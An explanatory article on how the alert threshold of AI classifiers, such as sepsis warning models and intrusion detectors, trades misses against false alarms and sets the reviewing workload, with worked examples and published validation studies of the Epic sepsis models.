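# How the threshold of an AI classifier sets the false-alarm load on human reviewers

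## Scores, thresholds and false alarms

Organisations use AI classifiers to sort through large numbers of cases and pick out the few that a person should look at. Hospitals score inpatients for the risk of sepsis, security teams score network traffic for signs of intrusion, and online platforms score posts for breaches of their rules. A higher score means that the classifier rates the condition as more likely. Someone chooses a threshold, and the system issues an alert for every case whose score reaches it. The alert goes to a reviewer, such as a nurse, radiologist, security analyst or moderator, who has to judge the case or act on it.

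Because the threshold can be set freely, the same classifier can send a reviewer three alerts a day or three hundred. A low threshold misses fewer real cases but produces more alerts on cases where nothing is wrong.

### One classifier at two thresholds

Take ten invented hospital patients, three of whom are deteriorating. The hospital starts with a threshold of 0.70 and then lowers it to 0.45.

| Patient | Score | Deteriorating? | Threshold 0.70 | Threshold 0.45 |
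|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | Yes | Hit | Hit |
| 2 | 0.81 | No | False alarm | False alarm |
| 3 | 0.74 | Yes | Hit | Hit |
| 4 | 0.63 | No | Correct silence | False alarm |
| 5 | 0.55 | No | Correct silence | False alarm |
| 6 | 0.48 | Yes | Miss | Hit |
| 7 | 0.37 | No | Correct silence | Correct silence |
| 8 | 0.29 | No | Correct silence | Correct silence |
| 9 | 0.16 | No | Correct silence | Correct silence |
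| 10 | 0.08 | No | Correct silence | Correct silence |

Every case ends in one of four outcomes. A hit (true positive) is an alert on a case that has the condition, and a miss (false negative) is no alert on such a case. A false alarm (false positive) is an alert on a case that does not have the condition, and a correct silence (true negative) is no alert on such a case. Lowering the threshold changed no scores, but it turned patient 6 from a miss into a hit and added false alarms on patients 4 and 5.

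Write H, M, F and C for the numbers of hits, misses, false alarms and correct silences. The usual measures are then simple fractions:

| Measure | Formula | At 0.70 | At 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity: share of real cases flagged | H / (H + M) | 2/3 = 67% | 3/3 = 100% |
| False positive rate: share of cases without the condition flagged | F / (F + C) | 1/7 = 14% | 3/7 = 43% |
| Base rate: share of all cases with the condition | (H + M) / (H + M + F + C) | 3/10 = 30% | 3/10 = 30% |
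| Precision: share of alerts that are correct | H / (H + F) | 2/3 = 67% | 3/6 = 50% |
| Number needed to evaluate: alerts reviewed per real case found | (H + F) / H = 1 / precision | 1.5 | 2 |

Sensitivity and the false positive rate describe the classifier at a given threshold, and calculating them requires counting the cases that raised no alert. A reviewer sees only the alerts. For this reason, Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) argue in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* that operators can roughly estimate precision, the share of alerts that are correct, from experience, but not the other two rates. Precision also falls as the condition gets rarer, even if the classifier and threshold stay the same.

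The number needed to evaluate is the average number of warnings staff must check to find one real case, which is the inverse of precision. *From perception to response* (Dong and Yang, 2026), a review of wearable monitors for hospital inpatients, describes a warning algorithm that researchers ran on past data. It produced about one warning per patient per day with a precision of 0.7%, so staff would have had to evaluate 152 warnings for each real case.

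### Why no threshold removes both errors

In the table, patient 2 is well and scores 0.81, while patient 6 is deteriorating and scores 0.48. Any threshold low enough to flag patient 6 also flags patient 2. This kind of overlap is normal in signal detection theory, which engineers developed for electronic signals in the 1950s and psychologists then adopted. The theory uses two distributions of scores, one for cases with the condition and one for cases without it.

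Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, illustrate the idea with eye pressure as a sign of glaucoma. In their simplified example, normal eyes have pressures from 0 to 40 units and diseased eyes from 10 to 50, so a reading between 10 and 40 can come from either. With the threshold at 30, sensitivity is the share of the diseased distribution at or above 30, and the false positive rate is the share of the normal distribution at or above 30. Lowering the threshold increases both, and raising it reduces both. The *Scurich SDT project Final Report* (2022) from CREATE, a homeland-security research centre at the University of Southern California, makes the same point about passenger screening, where the scores of dangerous and harmless travellers overlap however accurate the algorithm is.

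The theory separates two things that everyday talk of "accuracy" runs together. One is how far apart the two distributions lie. If both are bell curves of equal spread, the measure is d′ ("d-prime"), the distance between their centres in standard deviations, and one can recover it from the observed rates:

d′ = z(sensitivity) − z(false positive rate)

Here z turns a proportion into the matching number of standard deviations on a normal curve. A d′ of zero means the scores carry no information about the condition. The threshold can sit anywhere on the scale, whatever d′ is.

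In *A Process Model of Trust in Automation*, Zuniga, McCurry and Trafton (2014) built four simulated alert systems that were equally good at telling real events from non-events. All had a d′ of 2.32. The first caught 67% of real events with a false positive rate of 3%, and the others caught 75% at 5%, 85% at 10% and 91% at 15%. On a stream of mostly uneventful cases, the last would produce about five times as many false alarms as the first.

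### The ROC curve

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity on the vertical axis against the false positive rate on the horizontal axis for every possible threshold. Very strict thresholds, which flag almost nothing, are at the bottom left, and very lenient ones, which flag almost everything, are at the top right. Changing the threshold moves the system along the curve, so improving one rate worsens the other.

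As the threshold falls, each additional point of false positive rate adds less sensitivity, because the ROC curve flattens. The curve's slope at any threshold is the height of the real-case distribution there divided by the height of the non-case distribution. In the glaucoma example, the slope is about 2 at a pressure of 30, so lowering the threshold slightly adds about two percentage points of sensitivity for each point of false positive rate. At a pressure of 20, the slope is about one half, so each point of false positive rate adds only about half a point of sensitivity.

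A better classifier has a different curve, one that bows further towards the top left corner. Swets and colleagues give two illustrative settings for mammography. If radiologists call women back when the estimated probability of cancer reaches 5%, they catch 80% of cancers and flag 20% of the women without cancer. If they lower the threshold to 2%, they catch 95% and flag 50%. Both settings give a d′ of roughly 1.7, so they lie close to the same curve. A classifier with a d′ of 2.32 would catch 93% of cancers at a false positive rate of 20%. If the clinic instead held sensitivity at 80%, the false positive rate would drop to 7%. The clinic can use the improvement to reduce misses or false alarms, but if it uses all of it to reduce misses, its reviewers will face as many false alarms as before.

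Developers often summarize the whole curve by the area under it, which runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1.0 for perfect separation. The area equals the chance that a randomly chosen case with the condition scores higher than a randomly chosen case without it. It is a fair measure of the classifier, but it can't be used to work out the alert load because it doesn't depend on the threshold.

People who make yes-or-no judgments apply a threshold even when nobody has set one. In the 1970s the US Air Force took 149 metal specimens to 17 bases and asked technicians whether each had a crack; 121 technicians used ultrasound and 133 used eddy-current displays. Swets and colleagues report that false positive rates ranged from zero to almost 100%. Skill also differed a good deal between bases, but the spread shows that technicians examining the same specimens required very different amounts of evidence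 before reporting a crack.

### The fail-safe argument

Designers of warning systems mostly choose low thresholds. The usual reason, according to Wickens and Colcombe (2007) in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, is that designers assume a miss does more harm than a false alarm. A missed crack in an aircraft wing can kill everyone on board, while a false alarm keeps a sound aircraft on the ground for a day. Fear of lawsuits also helped to make hospital alarms highly sensitive, and therefore highly prone to false positives, according to *Correlating data from different sensors to increase the positive predictive value*.

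Wickens and Colcombe ran a simulated collision-warning task that illustrates the trade-off between misses and false alarms. In each condition with a plain on-off alert, student pilots met 80 aircraft, 46 of them on a conflicting course. At a neutral threshold, the system flagged 36 of the conflicts, missed 10 and gave 10 false alarms. At a lower threshold, it flagged 42, missed 4 and gave 16 false alarms. Six more warnings of possible collisions are easily worth six more false alarms. The trade was this favorable because more than half of the aircraft were in conflict, a far higher share than on an ordinary flight.

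The argument for a lower threshold is flawed when it treats each false alarm as an isolated nuisance and assumes that reviewers will act on true alerts. A true alert helps only if the reviewer acts on it, and frequent false alarms can teach reviewers to ignore alerts. In an invented example, a hospital's system flags 80% of real cases and reviewers act on 95% of those alerts, so they deal with 76 of every 100 real cases. The hospital then lowers the threshold and sensitivity rises to 95%, but with more false alarms, reviewers act on only 75% of the true alerts. They now deal with about 71 of every 100 real cases. The lower threshold would help only if they kept acting on more than 80% of true alerts. Laboratory results differ on whether compliance (acting on an alert) really drops like this and on what happens to reliance (trusting the absence of an alert). Wickens and Colcombe concluded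 that some bias towards false alarms was justified in their task, because a system prone to misses did more harm.

The burden of a false alarm also depends on how hard the alert is to check. *Hospital Is Not the Home*, which draws lessons from acute care delivered in patients' own homes, notes that hospital staff can go and examine the patient. When the patient is at home, a false alarm may mean waking the household or sending a paramedic unnecessarily, so a threshold that is acceptable on a ward can be too low for home care.

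Buyers have often written specifications that ignore the reviewer. Swets and colleagues reported in 2000 that purchasers of cockpit warning systems commonly demanded a high hit rate without mentioning a false positive rate, and that manufacturers complied. By then, officials were asking whether pilots would keep responding quickly if only one alarm in twenty was true. A few years earlier, the Federal Aviation Administration had ordered airlines to shut down their collision-warning devices because the devices distracted pilots and controllers so badly.

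### Three meanings of "false alarm"

So far, "false alarm" has meant an alert on a case that does not have the condition. People who work with alerts use the phrase more loosely, for at least three different complaints.

The simplest kind of false alarm is an alert for a problem that doesn't exist. OpenAnesthesia's *Clinical alarms and alarm fatigue* gives the example of electrocautery, in which a surgeon cuts or seals tissue with electric current. The interference can distort the heart trace and set off the monitor while the heart is beating normally.

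Another complaint is about alerts that are correct but require no action. For example, a patient's oxygen level dips but recovers by itself before anyone reaches the bed. Clinical writers call such alarms nonactionable. *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets* explains that, under the international standard for medical alarms, an alarm is actionable if staff are expected to step in within a set time to prevent or counteract a decline, and that fewer than 23% of alarms in intensive care qualify. Security analysts call such alerts benign triggers. A tool might correctly report an outdated version of Java, for instance, which the team ignores because an old system needs that version. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) examined 115 million network alerts at one American research computing centre. They classed 49% as benign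 triggers and at least 27% as real attacks that failed, and could tie only 0.01% to successful attacks. They do not expect these proportions to apply to other centres. Treating the 0.01% as the tool's precision would count many accurate alerts as errors.

Finally, an alert can be correct but give the reviewer no new information. Examples include sepsis alerts that arrive after the doctor has started antibiotics and many of the bedside alarms that nurses set off by handling the patient. *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information* cites a count by Lawless of 2,176 alarms over seven days in a children's intensive care unit. Staff judged 1,481 (68%) false and attributed another 576 (26%) to their own manipulations. Only 119 (about 5%) led to a change in treatment.

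All three take up the reviewer's time, but a higher threshold mainly reduces wrong alerts, which tend to score lower than true ones. A patient already on antibiotics for sepsis may well have one of the highest scores on the ward. *Computational approaches to alleviate alarm fatigue in intensive care medicine*, a systematic review, found that most work on reducing the number of alarms considered only whether an alarm was technically correct, not whether it was clinically relevant. Relevance is harder to define. In AACN's *AJCC Article*, a news item from the American Association of Critical-Care Nurses, the nursing researcher Ruppel calls it subjective and points out that nurses may use alarms to follow a patient's progress even when there is nothing to do.

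Published false-alarm figures therefore vary with the definition. In Lawless's count, 68% of alarms are false if only wrong alarms qualify, and about 94% if the staff-induced ones are included. The medical literature repeatedly gives a range of 80–99%, but not always for the same quantity. *Correlating data from different sensors to increase the positive predictive value* gives it for false positives, while *Types and Frequency of Infusion Pump Alarms* gives it for alarms that are clinically insignificant or need no intervention.

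The choice of denominator can change the result even more. In one hospital study that Dong and Yang review, a wearable patch generated 972 alerts, of which 878 were technical or system messages and 94 concerned the patient's physiology. Two reviewers judged 33 of the 94 true and 41 false, and could not settle the other 20. Precision was therefore 35% for the physiological alerts, 45% if the unsettled cases are excluded, or 3% for all the alerts that reached the nurses' phones and screens.

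"False alarm rate" is ambiguous. In signal detection work it means the false positive rate, which is the share of cases without the condition that set off an alarm. Hospital studies often report the share of alarms that were false, which is 1 minus precision. *Early Warning Scores to Support Continuous Wireless Vital Sign Monitoring* reports that 83.6% of alarms on single vital signs were false, but that figure alone doesn't show how often the system alarmed on patients who were well. Many studies could not report the false positive rate because their researchers labelled the alarms but did not count how often the system was correctly silent.

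## How a lower threshold changes the number and mix of alerts

A hospital or security team can estimate its alert load before it switches a classifier on. It needs the sensitivity and false positive rate at the chosen threshold, and a rough idea of how common the condition is. Suppose the classifier scores N cases. N × base rate of them have the condition, and the system flags a share of these equal to its sensitivity. The other N × (1 − base rate) do not have it, and the system flags a share of these equal to its false positive rate. Together:

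alerts = N × [base rate × sensitivity + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate]

The first term in the brackets covers the true alerts, so precision is that term divided by the whole bracket:

precision = (base rate × sensitivity) / [base rate × sensitivity + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate]

The second formula does not depend on N, so if a hospital scores twice as many similar patients, the number of alerts doubles but precision stays the same. When the condition is rare, the false positive rate applies to nearly all patients, so even a small rate can produce far more false alarms than true alerts.

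### Ten thousand cases at three thresholds

Three of the patients in the ten-patient table were deteriorating, which made the lower threshold seem to add few false alarms. The rate is much lower on a general hospital ward. Romero-Brufau, Huddleston and colleagues (2015) put it at about 0.02 per patient per day in *Why the C-statistic is not informative to evaluate early warning scores*.

So take a larger invented example with a base rate of 2%. A classifier scores 10,000 cases, of which 200 have the condition and 9,800 do not. The scores of the two groups follow bell curves of equal spread with a d′ of 2, and a reviewer needs five minutes for each alert. Rearranging the formula for d′ gives the false positive rate that goes with any sensitivity:

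z(false positive rate) = z(sensitivity) − d′

For a sensitivity of 80%, z is 0.84, so z of the false positive rate is −1.16, which corresponds to a rate of 12.3%.

| Sensitivity | False positive rate | True alerts | False alarms | Precision | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4.0% | 120 | 395 | 23% | 43 hours |
| 80% | 12.3% | 160 | 1,209 | 12% | 114 hours |
| 95% | 36.1% | 190 | 3,541 | 5% | 311 hours |

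Reviewers find 70 more cases at the threshold in the bottom row than at the one in the top row, and spend 268 more hours doing so. Their workload rises from about one person-week to nearly eight.

### The added alerts are worse than the average

Precision is an average over all the alerts, and the alerts that a lower threshold adds are less likely than average to be correct. Going from 60% to 80% sensitivity finds 40 more cases and adds 814 false alarms, about 20 for each extra case. Going from 80% to 95% finds only 30 more and adds 2,332 false alarms, about 78 for each extra case. Someone who looked only at the bottom row would see about 19 false alarms per true alert and could easily miss that the last 30 cases came with about 78 each.

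The same calculation works for a very small change in the threshold. The share of newly added alerts that are correct follows from the slope of the ROC curve:

precision at the margin = (base rate × slope) / (base rate × slope + 1 − base rate)

| Sensitivity | Slope of ROC curve | Precision of all alerts | Precision at the margin | False alarms per extra case at the margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
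| 60% | 4.5 | 23% | 8.3% | 11 |
| 80% | 1.4 | 12% | 2.7% | 36 |
| 95% | 0.28 | 5% | 0.6% | 178 |

If the score is calibrated, precision at the margin equals the threshold, so the formula isn't needed. A calibrated score of 0.2 means that 20% of cases with that score have the condition. When a hospital lowers its threshold slightly from 0.2, the added cases all score just under 0.2, so just under 20% of them have the condition. If the classifier in the example were calibrated, the three rows would correspond to thresholds of 0.083, 0.027 and 0.006.

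This is why a sensible threshold on a risk score can look surprisingly low. A threshold of 0.5 flags only cases that are more likely than not to be real, and in the example it would catch just 34 of the 200 real cases, with about 16 false alarms. Setting a threshold on a calibrated score means choosing the lowest probability at which a reviewer should still look at a case. The right choice depends on how much harm a miss would do and how much time reviewers have.

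### Rare conditions

If the condition affects 0.1% of cases instead of 2%, and the classifier and threshold stay at the 80% row, only 10 of the 10,000 cases have the condition. The system catches 8 of them and gives 1,232 false alarms, so precision is 0.6%. Although there are 95% fewer cases to find, review time falls only from 114 hours to 103, because most of the work came from cases without the condition, and there are now slightly more of those.

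People tend to overlook the base rate when they judge a positive result. Romero-Brufau and colleagues describe an 18-year-old blood donor whose HIV test came back reactive. The test had a sensitivity of almost 100% and a false positive rate of 0.5%. Only about 2 in 10,000 women like her carried the virus at the time, so her chance of being infected was around 4%.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applies the same reasoning to computer security. Its hypothetical example is a small installation with a few tens of workstations and one security officer. Each day, the installation logs 1,000,000 records and has two attempted intrusions, each of which leaves traces in about ten records. The base rate is therefore 20 in 1,000,000, or 0.002%.

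Even a detector that catches every intrusion then needs a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. If it catches 70% of intrusions at the same false positive rate, the share of real alarms falls only slightly, from 66% to 58%. If it catches every intrusion but its false positive rate rises to 1 in 1,000, the share falls to about 2%. Axelsson concluded that an intrusion detector's usefulness is limited mainly by how well it suppresses false alarms and much less by how well it recognises attacks.

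The 2% case also shows that a manageable number of alerts can still be mostly false. Axelsson groups the records into 100,000 events a day, so a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 means about 100 false alarms daily. An organisation might well decide that it can handle roughly that many alerts. But the officer would find at most two intrusions among them, and Axelsson expected that people would soon stop caring when the alarm went off. He acknowledged that nobody had run experiments on this in computer security and that he was borrowing from studies of power stations and other industrial plants.

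He then compared his requirement with published tests of detectors. Several had false positive rates ten to a thousand times too high. The best, including one that used a statistical model of normal program behaviour, came close to meeting the requirement, though he doubted how far those results would carry over to live networks.

Axelsson assumed his base rate, which depends partly on what counts as a case. He noted that researchers had not settled how much data a detector should examine before it can be said to have missed an intrusion. He didn't expect the false-alarm problem to ease, because faster computers would log more harmless activity and intrusions were unlikely to grow as fast. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that acting on every signal is costly, but ignoring the signals makes the detector useless.

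### What the area under the ROC curve leaves out

The classifier in the 10,000-case example has an area under the ROC curve (AUROC, also called the C-statistic) of 0.92 in all three rows of the table, although review time ranges from 43 to 311 hours. The AUROC also stays at 0.92 when the base rate drops to 0.1% and precision at 80% sensitivity falls from 12% to 0.6%.

AUROC does not depend on the threshold or the base rate, and it gives weight to thresholds that nobody would use. In the example, the bottom row has a false positive rate of 36%, which produces 3,541 false alarms. Almost two-thirds of the ROC curve's horizontal axis lies beyond that point, where reviewers would face even more false alarms, but performance there still counts towards the area.

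The false positive rate does not account for the base rate either, so a developer might describe two versions of a classifier as excellent even though one has half the precision of the other. Romero-Brufau and colleagues calculate that, with a sensitivity of 99% and a base rate of 2%, raising the false positive rate from 1% to 4% lowers precision from about 66% to 33%.

They also compare two invented early warning scores for hospital patients. Red has an AUROC of 0.93 and Blue has 0.88, so a hospital choosing by AUROC would buy Red. But Red's precision peaks at about 11%, at a threshold where it catches 85% of deteriorating patients and produces 16 alerts a day for every 100 patients. Blue can catch 70% of deteriorating patients with a precision of 30%. The article gives its load as 6 alerts a day, though the formula above gives closer to 5. Either way, Blue finds somewhat fewer deteriorating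 patients but produces only about a third as many alerts. This can happen because the two ROC curves cross, and Blue is better in the region that a busy ward would use.

*Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (2026), a study of how AI warnings work when staff time is limited, found a similar reversal in data from 85,160 patient encounters at eight New York hospitals. It reports that an algorithm with a higher AUROC can do less good than one with a lower AUROC, even when each runs at its own best threshold.

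There is a reasonable case for AUROC, and Romero-Brufau and colleagues accept part of it. AUROC doesn't depend on the base rate, which makes sense for an ordinary diagnostic test because its developers don't know which patients doctors will use it on. Precision measured in one hospital also doesn't carry over to another where the condition is rarer. But an early warning score runs on every patient on the ward, and the hospital knows roughly how often those patients deteriorate.

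They recommend reporting sensitivity at each plausible threshold alongside precision, the number needed to evaluate, or the expected number of alerts per day. The daily count is easy to discuss with the staff who will receive the alerts. They also warn, from experience, that if a system produces too few alerts, staff forget what to do when one arrives.

*Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis* describes a model for emergency departments whose developers wanted to find 80% of sepsis patients with no more than 15 false alarms a day. In a test on 93,733 visits over 15 months, the model had a sensitivity of 76.4% and a false positive rate of 4.7%, or about ten false alarms a day. Only 549 of the 132,748 visits in the development data involved confirmed sepsis. At that base rate, precision would be about 6%, despite an AUROC of 0.953.

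### The Michigan study of the first Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment improves survival. Epic Systems, a large American supplier of electronic health records, used data from 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems to build a model that predicts sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model, which gives each inpatient a score from 0 to 100, intended as the percentage chance of developing sepsis. Epic released a second version in November 2022, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, so the results below are mostly of historical interest for the product itself, but they are still an unusually detailed record of one classifier at known thresholds.

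Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the first version on 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan's hospitals between December 2018 and October 2019. They counted an alert when the score, which the system recalculated every 15 minutes, reached 6. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 hospitalizations, or about 7%. The published totals give these four outcomes:

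| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 |

The model flagged 18% of all hospitalizations and still missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Precision was 12%, so staff would have had to evaluate about 8 patients to find one with sepsis. The article originally gave this number as 15, and much of the early coverage repeated that figure. The journal corrected it to 8 in *Errors in Table 2 and Results* (2021).

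That figure assumes that staff evaluate each patient once, at the first alert, and that sepsis at any later point in the stay counts as a success. Wong and colleagues also considered staff who re-evaluate a patient every time the score exceeds 6 and look for sepsis within the next four hours. Those staff would need 109 evaluations to find one case of sepsis, according to the trade publication Healthcare Innovation.

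Many of the correct alerts would have given doctors little new information. Of the 843 patients with sepsis whom the model flagged, 660 received antibiotics on time anyway. An alert might have made a difference for the other 183, or one for every 38 patients flagged. Even if staff checked each flagged patient only once, for five minutes, they would spend more than three hours for each patient an alert might have helped.

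The University of Michigan study measured an AUROC of 0.63 for Epic's sepsis model, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The results differ partly because the two defined sepsis differently. Karandeep Singh, one of the study's researchers, explains in the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified cases by billing codes and dated their onset to when a clinician intervened. A model trained that way learns to predict sepsis that clinicians have already recognised. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one federal agencies use and excluded scores recorded after a clinician had intervened.

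### Epic's reply

Epic disputed the findings in a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company said the researchers had used a hypothetical configuration, with a low threshold suited to a rapid response team that "wants to cast a wide net". It said attending physicians and nurses should have a higher threshold, which would produce fewer false alarms, and that each health system must set its own thresholds for each type of user. Epic also said that in real use the model would probably have picked up the 183 patients whom clinicians might otherwise have missed.

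A team whose whole job is to check deteriorating patients can tolerate more false alarms than a nurse who has other work. Singh states in Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that his own hospital used an alerting threshold of 6 in practice, which is within Epic's recommended range of 5 to 8.

A low threshold also can't explain why the classifier missed 67% of cases, because raising the threshold would have reduced false alarms but missed even more cases. The Michigan rates correspond to a d′ of only about 0.5, and when a classifier separates the two groups this poorly, a stricter threshold mainly reduces the number of cases found. If the scores followed bell curves of equal spread, a threshold high enough to halve the number of alerts would have cut sensitivity from 33% to about 20% and raised precision only from 12% to about 14%.

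Data from North Carolina allow a more direct test. Schertz, Lenoir and colleagues (2023), in *Sepsis Prediction Model for Determining Sepsis vs SIRS, qSOFA, and SOFA*, examined 60,507 admissions to five hospitals, of which 2.7% involved sepsis, and published the model's error rates at every threshold from 5 to 10. The alert formula turns those rates into workload:

| Threshold | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Patients flagged per 1,000 admissions | Precision |
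|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 47% | 483 | 5% |
| 6 | 92% | 38% | 395 | 6% |
| 7 | 89% | 32% | 336 | 7% |
| 8 | 85% | 27% | 286 | 8% |
| 9 | 82% | 23% | 246 | 9% |
| 10 | 78% | 19% | 206 | 10% |

Epic's advice does help in one way, since raising the threshold from 6 to 10 roughly halves the number of patients flagged. Sensitivity falls by 14 percentage points, so the model misses about 230 more of the 1,663 sepsis cases, and there are about 11,000 fewer false alarms. A hospital could reasonably accept that trade, depending on how long a check takes. But a threshold of 10 is already above the recommended range, and nine in ten alerts at that threshold are still false.

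The sensitivities in this table are far higher than Michigan's 33%, largely because Schertz and colleagues counted a case as caught if the score reached the threshold at any time during the stay. The model uses antibiotic orders as an input, so the score rises after a doctor has begun treatment. To see how often the score reached the threshold before doctors acted, the researchers checked it 15 minutes before the first order for antibiotics or a blood culture. By then, the score had reached a threshold of 8 in only 20% of the sepsis admissions they analysed for timing. Among admissions that ever reached 8, the score did so a median of 68 minutes too late. A higher threshold can only delay the alert, since a rising score reaches 6 no later than it reaches 8.

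### The same threshold in different hospitals

Two county emergency departments in Houston also ran the first Epic model at a threshold of 6. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) found in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* that the model alerted on 7,183 of 145,885 visits in 2023, or 4.9%. That is about a quarter of the share flagged in Michigan and about an eighth of the share flagged in North Carolina.

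| Setting, threshold of 6 | Base rate | Share flagged | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, inpatients | 7% | 18% | 33% | 17% | 12% |
| North Carolina, inpatients | 2.7% | 39% | 92% | 38% | 6% |
| Houston, emergency visits | 3.7% | 4.9% | 41% | 3.5% | 31% |

Base rates alone can't explain this, because the false positive rate also ranges from 3.5% to 38%. The proportion of people without sepsis who reach a threshold of 6 depends on which patients are scored. Most visitors to an emergency department are less ill than hospital inpatients and stay for less time, so fewer of them are likely to reach a high score. The Houston system also displayed an alert only if a clinician opened the patient's chart. The studies defined sepsis differently, and two of them counted scores from after treatment began, which the Michigan study did not.

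Houston's precision of 31% also depends on a generous time window. An alert counted as correct if the patient had sepsis at any point in the visit or the hospital stay that followed, and in half of those cases the alert came after the sepsis had begun. When sepsis had to occur within six hours of the alert, precision fell to 7.6%, because 1,703 alerts on patients who did have sepsis then counted as false alarms. A hospital that wanted early warning would care about the lower figure, but one checking whether the model recognised sick patients at all might prefer the higher one.

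An early evaluation in Colorado shows how much a high base rate can raise a model's precision. Bennett, Russell and colleagues (2019), in *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System*, reported a precision of 44% and a sensitivity of 66% at a threshold of 5. One of the co-authors worked for Epic. Their definition of sepsis relied on diagnosis codes, and 18% of hospitalizations met it. Their figures imply a false positive rate of about 19%, close to Michigan's 17%. At Michigan's lower base rate, the same error rates would have produced a precision of about 20%.

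Error rates, however, can change with the base rate. Malcom, in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, describes research that found the model performed worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. Patients with other serious conditions may resemble sepsis patients on the measurements the model uses, which would make the two score distributions overlap more. A hospital with many sepsis cases might therefore gain precision from the higher base rate but lose some of it to a higher false positive rate.

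The mix of patients can also change within one hospital. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, applied a threshold of 6 to scores from before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case, counting at most one alert per patient per day. Three weeks before the first case, 9% of patients triggered an alert each day, and three weeks after it, 21% did. Daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363, even though the number of patients fell by 35%, partly because hospitals had cancelled planned operations. The researchers did not measure whether the alerts were correct, but many may have been, since the remaining patients were sicker on average. In April 2020, the University of Michigan paused the system after nurses complained of too many alerts.

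## Repeated scoring and the silencing of repeat alerts

The 24-hospital study of the first Epic model counted at most one alert per patient per day. But the model scores each patient every 15 minutes, or 96 times a day, so someone who stays ill can reach the threshold dozens of times. When a system rescores the same cases, its measured alert load depends on how repeat alerts are counted as well as on the threshold.

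Suppose software scores each of a ward's 100 patients 96 times in one day. Ten patients reach the threshold 12 times each, which gives 10 flagged patients and 120 high scores (scores at or above the threshold). If the software allows one alert per patient every eight hours, nurses receive between 10 and 30 alerts. A vendor could truthfully report the number of flagged patients, high scores or alerts.

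### How a small error rate adds up

Suppose each score on a well patient has a 1% chance of reaching the threshold. If the scores were independent of each other, the chance of at least one false alarm in n scores would be:

1 − (1 − false positive rate per score)ⁿ

For one day of 96 scores this gives 62%, and for three days it gives 94%.

Scores taken 15 minutes apart are not independent, because they describe the same patient and mostly use the same laboratory results. The high scores therefore cluster in fewer patients than the formula suggests. The average number of high scores is still about one per patient per day (96 × 1%). In the most extreme case, 1% of patients would score above the threshold all day and the other 99% would never reach it.

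The gap can be very large. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), 4% of the scores of University of Michigan patients who never developed sepsis were above the study's threshold. If the scores were independent, a patient with the median number of scores, 93, would have had a 98% chance of at least one false alarm. In fact, the model flagged 17% of patients without sepsis.

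Boulanger (2026), in *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support*, found similar clustering in a bedside-monitoring system for cardiac intensive care. An average patient's 86 scores provided only about as much information about the classifier's accuracy as six independent scores would.

### The second Epic model at four health systems

Each hospital can tune Epic's second sepsis model on its own past patients. By August 2025, Epic reported that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the original. Wong and colleagues tested the new version on 227,091 encounters (emergency visits and hospital stays) at four American health systems between 2023 and 2025. About 3.3% of the encounters involved sepsis. At each system, the researchers chose the threshold that the scores of 60% of the sepsis patients reached before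 their sepsis began.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| AUROC per encounter | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Precision per encounter | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median scores per patient | 93 | 83 | 16 | 11 |
| High scores per correct one, if sepsis must follow within 4 hours | 69 | 60 | 24 | 43 |
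| The same, within 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
| The same, at any time in the stay | 8 | 4 | 7 | 4 |

As with the first model, hospitals can't safely use each other's thresholds, because the threshold needed for 60% sensitivity ranged from 14 to 37. The new model was clearly better than the old one, whose precision at that sensitivity was only 7% to 14% at these sites. But staff using the new model would still have had to check four to eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

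Staff face 21 to 35 high scores for every correct one if a score counts as correct only when sepsis follows within 12 hours, compared with 4 to 8 if sepsis at any later point in the stay counts. The first model's increase from 8 to 109 had similar causes.

Wong and colleagues describe 21 to 35 as the number of alerts a hospital must manage or silence to catch one case of sepsis. The real number of high scores per case caught is probably greater, because a patient can have up to 48 high scores in the last 12 hours before sepsis, and the calculation counts each as a separate success.

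The study's accuracy figures exclude patients who already met the sepsis criteria within the first hour, because Epic advises that the model is unreliable during that hour if the patient has no blood count result. At Michigan this removed 30% of the sepsis cases, so 60% sensitivity there corresponds to about 42% of all sepsis cases. The definition of sepsis also depends partly on doctors ordering cultures and antibiotics, so an alert that prompts those orders can help the patient meet the definition, and the alert then counts as correct. The researchers found no rise in recorded sepsis after the hospitals switched models, which suggests that this effect was small.

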